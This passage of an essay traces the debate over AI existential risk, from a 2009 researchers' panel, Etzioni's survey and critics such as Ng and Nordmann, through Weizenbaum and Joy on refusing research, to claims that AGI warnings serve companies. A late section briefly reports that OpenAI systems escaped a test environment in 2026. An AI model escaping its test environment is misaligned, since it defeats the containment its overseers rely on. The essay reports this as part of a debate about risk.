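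Horvitz went on to persuade Stanford University to host a hundred-year programme of studies, with a report every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among its topics and wrote that anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted," because study might show that the feared outcomes cannot happen. He also asked whether premature anxiety could slow or shut down valuable research. He wrote that hospitals were already slow to adopt AI methods that worked, and that people were dying unnecessarily as a result. This is the most serious form of the worry about bad regulation, because a false alarm can also harm people. But it is an argument against restricting AI, and Horvitz plainly did not see it as a reason to avoid studying the danger.

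### What changed within five years

In *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings had come from outside AI and struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

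Selman's main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. For over fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning, search and planning on the assumption that something else would supply the perceptual input, but nothing did. Even Thrun's robot car Stanley, in 2005, "drove around 'blind'," Selman said. Once perception worked, engineers could connect it to everything else the field had produced. The improvement came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Large companies had also begun to invest on a scale new to the field. Selman noted in an aside that researchers had not predicted the success of neural networks, and that many had given up on them.

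The panel's calm was therefore based on the state of the technology in 2009, which later changed for reasons its members had not foreseen. This does not make their judgement careless, but anyone who says it is too early to worry ought to specify what would show that the time had come, and the interim report contains no such criteria.

Selman wrote that more researchers now thought human-level AI was approaching, but they did not agree on what to do about it. He also found the comparison with 1975 discouraging because the biologists could contain their experiments physically and ban a few of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed, and driverless cars need much the same autonomy as drones. He thought it more promising to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate modules to monitor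 them.

### Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* whose headline said that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He was arguing against the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had done much to spread the worry. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent an anonymous questionnaire on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long records of important work. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and had one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows replied.

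| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni combined the last two rows. As Inverse also reported, 92.5 per cent of the fellows thought superintelligence would never come or was more than 25 years away, which he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon." He also thought the field had far to go because of a contest his institute had run. It offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of an eighth-grade science exam, and none of the 8,000 teams that entered scored above 60 per cent.

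Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had received the questionnaire and ticked "more than 25 years." Bostrom had asked about the danger directly in a survey of the hundred most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Bostrom had also not claimed that superintelligence was close, and he states in his book that its argument does not depend on an imminent breakthrough.

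The two sides largely agreed about the numbers but disagreed about whether a danger more than 25 years away counts as a danger now. Dafoe and Russell thought the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. They were right on this point, because the survey question did not distinguish between the views that mattered. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 and thought it would probably kill everyone would have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2500 and looked forward to it. They also joked that Etzioni could have announced that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. That headline would have been no better supported than his own, since 113 fellows had not answered and the question invited fellows to name a date.

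Etzioni replied that November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that scientists should judge claims about AI risk by data. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

His article was part of a longer dispute over who counts as an expert. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes how sceptics first asked for anyone besides internet cranks who believed in the danger, then asked for people who actually build AI after Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk had spoken up. But not all AI researchers who thought AGI was distant objected to discussing it. One joked in The Conversation that for the last 30 or 40 years his colleagues had been predicting AGI in 30 or 40 years. He also expected it to take that long and thought climate change was more pressing, but he had signed the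 January 2015 open letter that asked for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial.

Even if human-level machines are a long way off, whether it is too early to prepare for them depends on how long preparation will take. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) predicted a later arrival than most AI scientists did, but still argued that work should start because it would need several decades of research and coordination. If preparation takes thirty years, researchers can wait twenty years when the machines are fifty years away, but are already late when they are twenty-five years away. This argument is weak on the preparation time, for which nobody had much evidence, just as nobody had much for the arrival date.

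### Dumb machines and a crowded Mars

In February 2017 *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American computing society, printed two essays against alarm about AI. In *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*, Alan Bundy of Edinburgh objected that the alarm treats intelligence as a single scale, like IQ, that AI is steadily climbing. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI systems are superb at one thing and hopeless at everything else. The program that had recently beaten a world-class player at the board game Go could not play chess or move its own pieces. Bundy had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect general intelligence soon, though he did not think it impossible.

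Bundy feared machines that are too stupid, because people who see a program win at Go assume it is clever in other ways and trust it with work it cannot do. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space within seconds of launch, leaving no time for a human to intervene. A moonrise and a flock of geese had already set off earlier warning systems. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that started a nuclear war, and his group made this argument to scientists at Britain's Ministry of Defence.

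The story fits poorly with the argument for waiting, because Bundy and his colleagues foresaw a catastrophe from the design before anyone had built the system. They warned of it in time, as Wiener had asked scientists to do. But they had a specific proposal to criticise and a record of similar failures, and nobody in 2017 had either for superintelligence.

Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) objected mainly to the lack of evidence. Much of the case for existential risk, they wrote in *AI Dangers*, rests on "mere logical possibility." Many disasters are logically possible, and responding sensibly to one requires an estimate of the risk and an understanding of the mechanism behind it. They argued that climate science and gene editing offered both, but that AI was too immature. Neural networks had recently succeeded mostly at narrow tasks with large amounts of labelled data, and none of the programs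 improved themselves in the loop that Good had imagined. Dubhashi and Lappin considered the probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future "exceedingly small," but welcomed research on accidents that existing kinds of machine learning could cause.

Part of their argument works against their conclusion. They observed that AI advances in irregular and often unanticipated spurts, which is a reason to distrust anyone's confidence about the next few decades, including theirs. They also thought mass unemployment was the real threat, and cited reports that automation could eliminate up to half the jobs in countries like Sweden and the United States within a few decades. This forecast had better support than the singularity because some automation was already under way, but it was still long-term speculation about what machines will be able to do.

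Martin Smith's letter to the magazine, *Address the Consequences of AI in Advance*, granted most of the technical points. Smith thought the field might be one conceptual breakthrough away from AGI, after which existing hardware, sensors and algorithms would fall into place quickly. Since nobody knew when that would happen, he argued, "study of the consequences is not premature." Another reader, Abramson, complained that Bundy's four examples of successful AI left out recent advances in vision and speech. Bundy replied that she was extrapolating from success in a narrow area to success everywhere, which he had warned against, and that AGI "still looks distant."

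Ng had already given this side of the debate its most famous comparison in an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he put no effort into stopping AI from turning evil, just as he put none into "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars." He acknowledged that people might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, which would make it a pressing issue, but said it was "just not productive to work on that" now. Ng was then at Baidu, the Chinese search company, and he saw no realistic path from the software he was shipping to anything malevolent, so he worried more about jobs. By March 2016 he had shortened the comparison to a single line about killer robots, which *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported alongside his prediction of job losses.

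The longer version is the better argument because it depends on whether anyone can do useful work on the problem now. But Mars is a poor comparison. It would fill up slowly enough for people to notice and respond, while an intelligence explosion would leave them little time. Also, nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, whereas some companies were trying to build AGI. One was DeepMind, and according to the same interview, its co-founder Demis Hassabis had made an AI ethics board a condition of selling it to Google.

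### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, developed the general form of the objection in a dispute about nanotechnology. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) examines sentences that begin with a possible technology and end with a consequence that demands attention now. Partway through, these sentences start to treat the technology as something that will happen. For example, if medicine could conquer ageing, people would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some enthusiasts leave out this remote possibility and claim that anyone who doubts research on immortality today is complicit in murder.

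Nordmann made the same criticism of Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictures the year 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false," and that people should consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to show that the trend was real, he argued, but Bostrom was asking doubters to show that intelligent machines would not arrive. The criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom asked his readers only to consider the possibility. It does apply to anyone who argues that we must act as though human-level AI will arrive because we cannot rule it out.

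Nordmann also complained that ethical concern is "a scarce and valuable resource." In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) developed this argument in reply to ethicists who would rather raise an irrelevant worry than be caught unprepared. They argued that discussing machines that might one day read thoughts took time away from electrical implants that treated Parkinson's disease and could already alter patients' moods and personalities. Ethicists who debate a fantastic device also make it more credible, and the most visionary promoters of a technology are often the first to ask for an ethical debate.

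Neither work measures whether one kind of concern displaces the other. Nordmann and Rip's own account suggests that the total amount of concern can grow. Within six years of a call for more attention to the ethics of nanotechnology, the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers. They would reply that most of this effort had gone to the wrong questions.

Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, called the issue of speculation a red herring. She argued that a ban on speculative scenarios would leave science without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. In her view, ethicists should direct their attention according to how much is at stake, and neither nearness nor likelihood alone can settle that. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes a more modest defense of speculation about computing,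 that it lets people notice values and ask questions they would otherwise miss. Nordmann could accept that defense, since he did not object to philosophers using far-fetched cases as aids to thinking, so long as they did not present them as forecasts.

Nordmann proposed to tell a reasonable extrapolation from a fantasy by checking whether the vision is used to justify research that somebody is currently funding. If it is, he argued, critics should question the vision now, without having to decide whether it will come true. In 2007 few people paid for research meant to produce AGI. Once large companies did so openly, by Nordmann's test the vision warranted the scrutiny that Russell wanted, though critics would start by asking why anyone should want the machine.

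### Who had changed their minds by 2026

Horvitz and Selman moved furthest from the panel's position, both within a few years of it. Other experts reversed themselves much later. In *I was seriously wrong* (November 2026), Croxton reported that some now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research.

Etzioni has not joined the people he calls doomers, but he now agrees with them on some points. That autumn he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, a leading voice for stricter control of AI. Etzioni (2026) recounts in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's systems from a test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need, and neither view requires a belief in superintelligence.

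Some writers still defend the older view. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, and dismisses self-improving AI as a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, repeats Nordmann's complaint that fantasies about the end of the world distract from harms already happening. But both were responding to warnings from current and former employees of the leading AI companies, so it is no longer true, as it largely was in 2009, that only outsiders are alarmed.

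Ng's conclusion has not changed. In September 2026 he called warnings of extinction "much more science fiction than science" and said the industry spreads them for publicity and to shape regulation, according to *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026). In 2023 he had told a US Senate forum that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a century was about one in ten million. But his timeline seems to have changed. In 2015 he put evil AI hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, and in March 2026 he put AGI decades away (*Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away*, 2026). The two estimates concern different events, since he does not expect AGI to be evil. But advocates of early preparation say the work will take about as long as that, so the comparison with Mars now depends on its other claim, that nobody can work productively on the problem. Dubhashi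 and Lappin, who shared his doubts about superintelligence, had already praised some safety research in 2017.

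## The case that some research should be refused

Researchers can stop working on AGI if they believe the warnings about it. De Garis never stopped, and some critics suspect that worrying in public about a technology makes it easier to keep building it.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought he saw this happening more than fifty years ago. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) described the typical essay on that subject. The essayist praises what computers have done, admits some danger to privacy and jobs, argues that better technology will remove the danger, and ends by asking for more money for computer research. He has discussed the consequences without having to change anything about his work. Weizenbaum wrote that an ordinary person might ask whether anyone needs a giant data bank, while the technologist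 asks only how to make it safe.

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met a similar attitude in the late 1990s. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), he complained that people who knew about the dangers of new technologies told him bioethicists were already studying them, "as if awareness of what could happen is response enough."

Neither man had evidence that discussion keeps people from quitting. It could easily lead some to quit, since a scientist who has never heard the case against her project has no reason to leave it. Their complaint is more convincing about discussions that don't treat stopping as an option.

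### What Weizenbaum wanted computers kept out of

In 1966 Weizenbaum released ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's remarks into questions. He considered it a gimmick. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, he was disturbed when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some colleagues soon predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, was also uneasy about working in a Pentagon-funded department during the Vietnam War. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he told scientists they must learn to say no.

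Weizenbaum named two kinds of work that he would refuse. The first was work that he thought ought to disgust any civilised person, such as a proposal to connect an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. He included machine psychotherapy because it replaces a human relationship that depends on respect, understanding and love. The second was work with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. His example was speech recognition, which he expected governments to use to listen in on private conversations. Stephen Downes, who writes about education, finds these criteria weaker than the case for having moral limits, and notes that Weizenbaum admitted his judgements had no moral force on anyone but himself.

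Weizenbaum saw no limit in principle to how intelligent computers could become. But a computer would learn about the world through experiences very different from a person's, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), he also wrote that many surgeons come to see everybody as an object to cut and sew. He feared that a patient in therapy with a machine would likewise learn to see himself as an object.

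### The quarrel with McCarthy

McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, circulated a draft review of the book in March 1976. In it, McCarthy (1976) remarked that Weizenbaum's objections to analysing living things as mechanisms would, taken literally, rule out medicine and experimental biology. Weizenbaum answered on 16 April over the computer network that linked their universities, and McCarthy replied two days later.

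Much of the exchange was about manners and politics, including whether the book owed something to the New Left, but the serious part concerned power over research. In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) wrote that a movement for "technology assessment" was trying to get "power of approval over scientific work" and that Weizenbaum was helping it. He thought that if people came to regard a colleague's research as obscene, they would start to ask how to prevent it, so he wanted a definition of obscenity and asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of not being guilty of it. He challenged Weizenbaum to a debate at MIT on questions such as whether the idea of obscenity applies to research at all, and whether computer psychiatry would be immoral if its makers tested it for effectiveness and side effects, as doctors test treatments. He offered to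 leave out the Defense Department, which they had been arguing about to no purpose.

McCarthy's demand for a definition was fair. A student choosing a thesis topic needs to know what research would count as wrong, and she cannot learn that from a list of examples that disgusted one professor.

Weizenbaum had already rejected the idea behind the demand. He did not believe that people need expert guidance on moral questions, and he wanted dangerous views discussed, not suppressed. He accused McCarthy of being unable to imagine a discussion of reason that was not also about power, and concluded that this was why they talked past one another.

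McCarthy asked for a rule that other people could apply, because he was afraid of who would apply it. He therefore had little to offer a researcher who is convinced that her legal work is wrong. Weizenbaum was describing how a person of conscience decides for herself, and a rule would have taken that decision away from her. But his account gives little help when two honest colleagues' consciences disagree.

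The same thing happened over the word "cure". Weizenbaum pointed out that lobotomy "cures" some mental disorders, and McCarthy answered that a treatment that destroys the personality is no cure. Despite this apparent agreement, the medical trials McCarthy had in mind would measure only harm to patients, while Weizenbaum was mainly worried about what machine therapists would do to a whole culture's idea of a human being. They were closer on whether to do the research. McCarthy also thought that nobody should be working on a computer psychotherapist yet, because too little was known about how the mind works.

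Benjamin Kuipers (1976), writing from MIT's AI laboratory, offered a way around the impasse in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*. He argued that social scientists can say a good deal about how much common culture a psychiatrist needs to share with a patient, or a judge with a defendant. Using a computer that lacks this culture in such a role is a technical mistake, and critics can object to it without calling it obscene. This test would have given McCarthy's student something she could check. It would also allow a machine therapist once somebody showed that it shared enough culture with its patients, which Weizenbaum believed no computer could do.

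### The objections he did not answer

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote a calmer and more damaging review, *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He observed that almost any research on energy, communication or transport interesting enough to be useful in the next century would have unforeseeable side effects, so Weizenbaum's second criterion would forbid nearly all such research. A scientist's assurance that she has consulted her conscience is also little comfort when nobody else knows what she concluded. Buchanan also objected to a passage in which Weizenbaum asked why anyone should have to explain a refusal to treat life as an object. He argued that scientists who give no reasons for stopping research cannot expect the public and its representatives to make informed decisions about it.

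Buchanan preferred to make programs that can show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, so that their users can take responsibility for the result. This standard is stricter than it looks, though it sounds like the technologist's question that Weizenbaum mocked in 1972. The neural networks behind today's leading AI systems would often fail to meet it.

Weizenbaum had answered another critic, who made him angry, but in September 1976 he told Buchanan that he would not find the time to answer Buchanan's review because it was too deep to answer without considerable thought (Weizenbaum, 1976).

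The geneticist Joshua Lederberg doubted that anyone could identify dangerous inventions as confidently as Weizenbaum did. Lederberg (1976) wrote that speech recognition might make mass wiretapping irresistible, but might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. Both predictions were good, since telephones now take dictation and intelligence agencies can search recorded speech. Weizenbaum was also right that nobody would be able to take the technology back, although this is also true of useful technologies such as printing.

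Weizenbaum's refusal did not stop machine therapy either. The New Republic reports that soon after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice, the company's head of safety posted that she had felt "heard & warm" in a conversation with it and wondered whether this was what therapy was like. Weizenbaum and McCarthy were still arguing when McCarthy wrote in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986) that he had already commented on these views "at more than sufficient length."

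### Joy's proposal to give up some kinds of knowledge

Joy had spent his career building software and processors, and he came to the subject late. In 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would soon merge with robots or become them. Two years later he published his article in *Wired*, whose coverage of new technology had until then been mostly enthusiastic.

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics. The twentieth century's worst weapons needed rare materials or large facilities, but these technologies might need only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could misuse them. Their products might also copy themselves and, unlike a bomb, spread from a single accident. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought a robot species would soon follow.

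He first considered having people leave the Earth, but most would have to stay behind. He also considered having governments build defences, but he thought that defences strong enough to work would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge." He wanted it done by agreement, with inspections of laboratories and companies, an oath for scientists and engineers, and whistleblowers willing to speak out even if they suffered greatly for it. He admitted that inspection on this scale would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

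Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which led to a treaty against them in 1972. The example is more awkward than he acknowledged, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, and the treaty has never had inspectors. But the American decision did not depend on Soviet honesty. As Joy told it, the United States concluded that these weapons took great effort to invent and would then be easy for terrorists and hostile states to copy, so it was safer not to invent them. That reasoning applies to AI only if rivals can copy or steal what a leading laboratory makes, so it will not persuade a government that expects to keep its lead.

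Joy stayed in his job, working to make software more reliable, which he believed made the world safer. He wrote that if he came to believe the opposite he would be "morally obligated to stop this work," and he could imagine that day coming. Although he had just complained that awareness is not enough, his immediate hope was only for a much larger discussion.

### Brown and Duguid on the missing brakes

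John Seely Brown, who directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the social scientist Paul Duguid answered Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused him of tunnel vision. They argued that he saw technology advancing rapidly and unchecked because he had ignored how people respond to it, by protesting, suing, regulating and declining to buy.

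*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) gives good examples of technologies that did not advance as expected. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a nuclear reactor in every home. As late as 1974, experts predicted that the United States would have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but only about 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Genetically modified crops had looked unstoppable until boycotts and protests began. One company earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize was found where it should not have been. Brown and Duguid thought that refusal by individual scientists was a weak response to the threat Joy described. They wanted new institutions, like those societies had invented after earlier upheavals.

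This is slightly unfair to Joy, who had asked for treaties and inspections as well as individual courage. But Brown and Duguid were right that he extrapolated from the technology alone. They also saw harm in exaggerated alarm. Malthus's mistaken forecast of mass starvation had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor, and a society terrified of its laboratories might give up civil liberties too readily. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Kurzweil (2001) shared Joy's fear of self-copying technologies but rejected his remedy.

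Brown and Duguid's reassurance is less convincing for AI. It rested partly on their judgement that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language skills or common sense of a five-year-old, and machines now converse fluently. The social responses they described also took years to slow a technology, and worked best on products that customers could refuse to buy. They slowed nuclear power much more than nuclear weapons. Many of these responses were themselves refusals, as when farmers uprooted genetically modified crops. Brown and Duguid thought that a good warning often fails as a prophecy because society acts on it in time, but no one will act if everyone relies on society to respond.

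### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The usual reply to anyone who proposes to refuse is the replaceability argument, which holds that a researcher who refuses makes a sacrifice that prevents nothing. The argument depends on several assumptions, each of which can be false: that another researcher will do the same work, that they will do it just as soon and with just as much care, and that the refusal will have no other effect.

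Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten equally productive researchers need 60 months to build a dangerous system, and that its release carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Each month of delay gives people elsewhere time to improve safeguards, which lowers that chance by 0.1 percentage points. One of the ten, Maria, is thinking of leaving on the first day.

| If Maria leaves | Delay | Change in the chance of disaster |
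|---|---|---|
| An equally careful person replaces her at once | None | None |
| An equally careful person replaces her after six months | 0.6 months | −0.06 points |
| Nobody replaces her | 6.7 months | −0.67 points |
| Two colleagues follow her, and nobody replaces them | 25.7 months | −2.57 points |
| A less careful person replaces her at once and misses faults she would have caught | None | +1 point |

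The project needs 600 researcher-months of work. A six-month vacancy loses six, which a full team makes up in less than three weeks. Nine people would need 66.7 months to do all the work, and seven would need 85.7. So her departure matters little if the laboratory can replace her, more if her skills are scarce, and most if other people follow her. Others are unlikely to follow if she leaves quietly and cites family reasons.

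If a rival laboratory will release an equally dangerous system in month 62, the world gains at most two months, or 0.2 points, even if three people leave. To gain more, Maria would also have to influence the rival's staff or get both laboratories bound by the same rule. This is the best argument for preferring Joy's version of refusal, by common agreement, to Weizenbaum's.

People who stay usually have the bottom row of the table in mind. If Maria's care is worth a full percentage point, her leaving does harm even when nobody replaces her, because a delay of 6.7 months does not make up for losing that care. But she is badly placed to estimate how much her care is worth, partly because her salary depends on the answer. All ten researchers may also believe that they are more careful than whoever would replace them, and they cannot all be much more careful than one another.

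If everyone reasons as Maria does, ten people who each wish the project did not exist can each correctly conclude that leaving alone would change nothing, and so build it together. Weizenbaum answered this problem in the title of a 1986 talk to computer professionals, "Not without us", meaning that the work cannot go on if enough of them refuse. An edited extract, Zona-M's *Dear "Computer Professionals", this is for YOU* (2022), includes his explanation that they seldom think of refusing because their problems are presented to them in disguise, as harmless fairy tales about systems that "see" and "decide".

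Weizenbaum made a more basic objection in 1972, when he called the replaceability argument "thoroughly immoral". A hired killer is still a murderer even if his client would otherwise have hired someone else. The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point in 1973 with the story of George, an unemployed chemist who hates chemical weapons. George is offered a job developing them and learns that a more zealous man will take it if he declines. Judged by consequences alone, he should accept. Williams thought this missed something, because George is responsible for his own actions in a way that he is not responsible for the other man's.

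How far this helps Maria depends on why her work is objectionable. If the work is wrong in itself, as Weizenbaum thought machine psychotherapy was, she can't excuse it by saying that someone else would do it. If it is wrong only because of what it may lead to, as he thought of speech recognition, she has to ask whether leaving would make that outcome less likely. Most objections to AGI research are of this second kind, so it usually matters whether someone else would do the work.

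### Staying in order to build carefully

The leading AI companies have argued in their own documents for staying in the field. OpenAI's 2018 charter argues that the company must work at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) adds that researchers need access to the most capable systems to study dangers that appear only in them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes the company's position as a calculated bet and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

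This is Maria's bottom row applied to a whole company, and it is weaker at that scale. When Maria takes a job, she usually fills a place that somebody else would have filled, but a new company adds a competitor. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Each new company could sincerely claim to be more careful than the last, but each also put more pressure on the others to keep up. Anthropic saw this danger early. It wrote in *Core Views* that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and had started to release it once others had narrowed the gap. Anthropic is now one of the companies that others are trying to catch.

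The company's defenders can answer that safety methods spread from one company to the next, and that governments listen to firms with working systems. Both claims are plausible, but nobody knows whether these benefits outweigh the extra speed, because nobody knows how the field would have developed without the company.

OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to AGI first. So even a company committed to building AGI accepts that it should sometimes stand aside, though OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies. A company that builds dangerous systems only because others will do so anyway would lose that reason if an enforceable agreement stopped everyone. It should therefore want such an agreement, perhaps even the prohibition on superintelligence that an open letter called for in 2025,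 though people who argue from inevitability do not always draw this conclusion.

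## The case that talk of AGI serves its makers

A company that promises to build a dangerous technology more carefully than its rivals also tells its customers how powerful the technology will be. Some critics of the AI industry think that warnings about AGI do little except advertise the product, make the companies the leading authorities on how to govern it, and draw attention away from people whom AI has already harmed.

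The accusation returned in September 2026, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him. Many people suspected a business ploy. Samrat X and Sharma thought the executives might well be trying to fool everyone, and that AI might also be as dangerous as the executives said.

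Critics often make three claims at once: that the people who warn about AGI do not believe what they say, that they believe it but their warnings help the industry anyway, and that AGI is a bad goal or a muddled concept no matter who talks about it. Each claim needs different evidence. Proof that Amodei is afraid of AGI would clear him of insincerity, but Anthropic could still profit from his warnings, and AGI could still be a bad goal or a muddled concept.

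### Whether the people who warn believe it

The accusation of insincerity is hard to reconcile with the dates of some of the warnings. Wiener, Good and de Garis wrote theirs decades before there was an AGI company to promote, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out eight years before ChatGPT.

People usually stop pretending when it requires sacrifice, so what they have given up is a better test of their sincerity. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Coxon gave up his job at one of the leading companies. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep staff from telling regulators about safety risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) takes this as a sign that OpenAI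 wanted less talk of danger. Company staff also denied in 2026 that their fear was marketing, but this is weaker evidence because a denial requires no sacrifice.

These actions are good evidence about the people who took them, but not about the executives who stayed. An executive who asks the whole industry to slow down gives up nothing until it does, and if every company slowed equally, the leaders would keep their lead. The whistleblowers' complaint is also ambiguous, because a company might welcome its chief executive's talk about the fate of humanity and still stop an engineer from disclosing a specific fault in its testing.

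The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine *Prospect* (October 2026), that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. He does not accuse the companies of lying, and says Silicon Valley's leaders now seem to believe the myth themselves. He was dismayed that journalists asked so few questions about where the fears of Coxon and his colleague Evan Hubinger came from, and assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. Hubinger had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent.

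Ball is right that engineers' sincerity does not make them authorities on extinction. But he goes too far in saying that the real counter-argument is about framing rather than probabilities. If the chance of disaster were close to 10 per cent, it would matter very little who had framed the debate.

### How a sincere warning can help the industry

The critics' case is strongest when it does not depend on anyone lying. An investor who hears that a machine could end the world also hears that it will be immensely valuable if it doesn't. A minister may conclude that a hostile country must not get it first. If the builders are the only people who understand the danger, governments will ask them how to manage it. Nobody can sue over an extinction that has not happened, but contractors in Kenya who did traumatic, low-paid work for OpenAI have a grievance against a particular company.

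The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, develops most of this argument in *The AGI Mythology* (2025). It argues that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing into computing infrastructure and excuses almost any harm. For example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate damage from data centres on the grounds that people are not set up to solve climate change together. The argument for building more is that AGI has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now thinks warnings of extinction often have the same effect as the promises, because both portray flawed systems as all-powerful. It thinks the warnings also encourage an arms race with China. Technologists are then treated as experts in fields they do not know, while nurses have to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI on their patients.

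Coxon's resignation illustrates the point about authority. He accused Anthropic of behaving irresponsibly, and within days its chief executive was leading the discussion of what the industry should do.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of existential risk, by which they mean the risk of human extinction, has the effects critics describe. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, so they too have a stake in the debate. They found that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but thought the success of ChatGPT explained this better than fear did. They also thought executives dominate policy discussions because they were already rich and powerful. Tobacco and energy companies were just as prominent, even though they typically played down the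 risks of their products.

The first of these points is persuasive, and AI Now's own evidence about investment mostly concerns promises of AGI, not warnings. The comparison with tobacco is weaker, because the danger and the usefulness of AI often come from the same ability. A model that can find a way into a bank's computers can probably also help the bank secure them, whereas causing cancer doesn't make a cigarette more useful. An AI company can therefore gain from talking about danger in a way that a tobacco company cannot.

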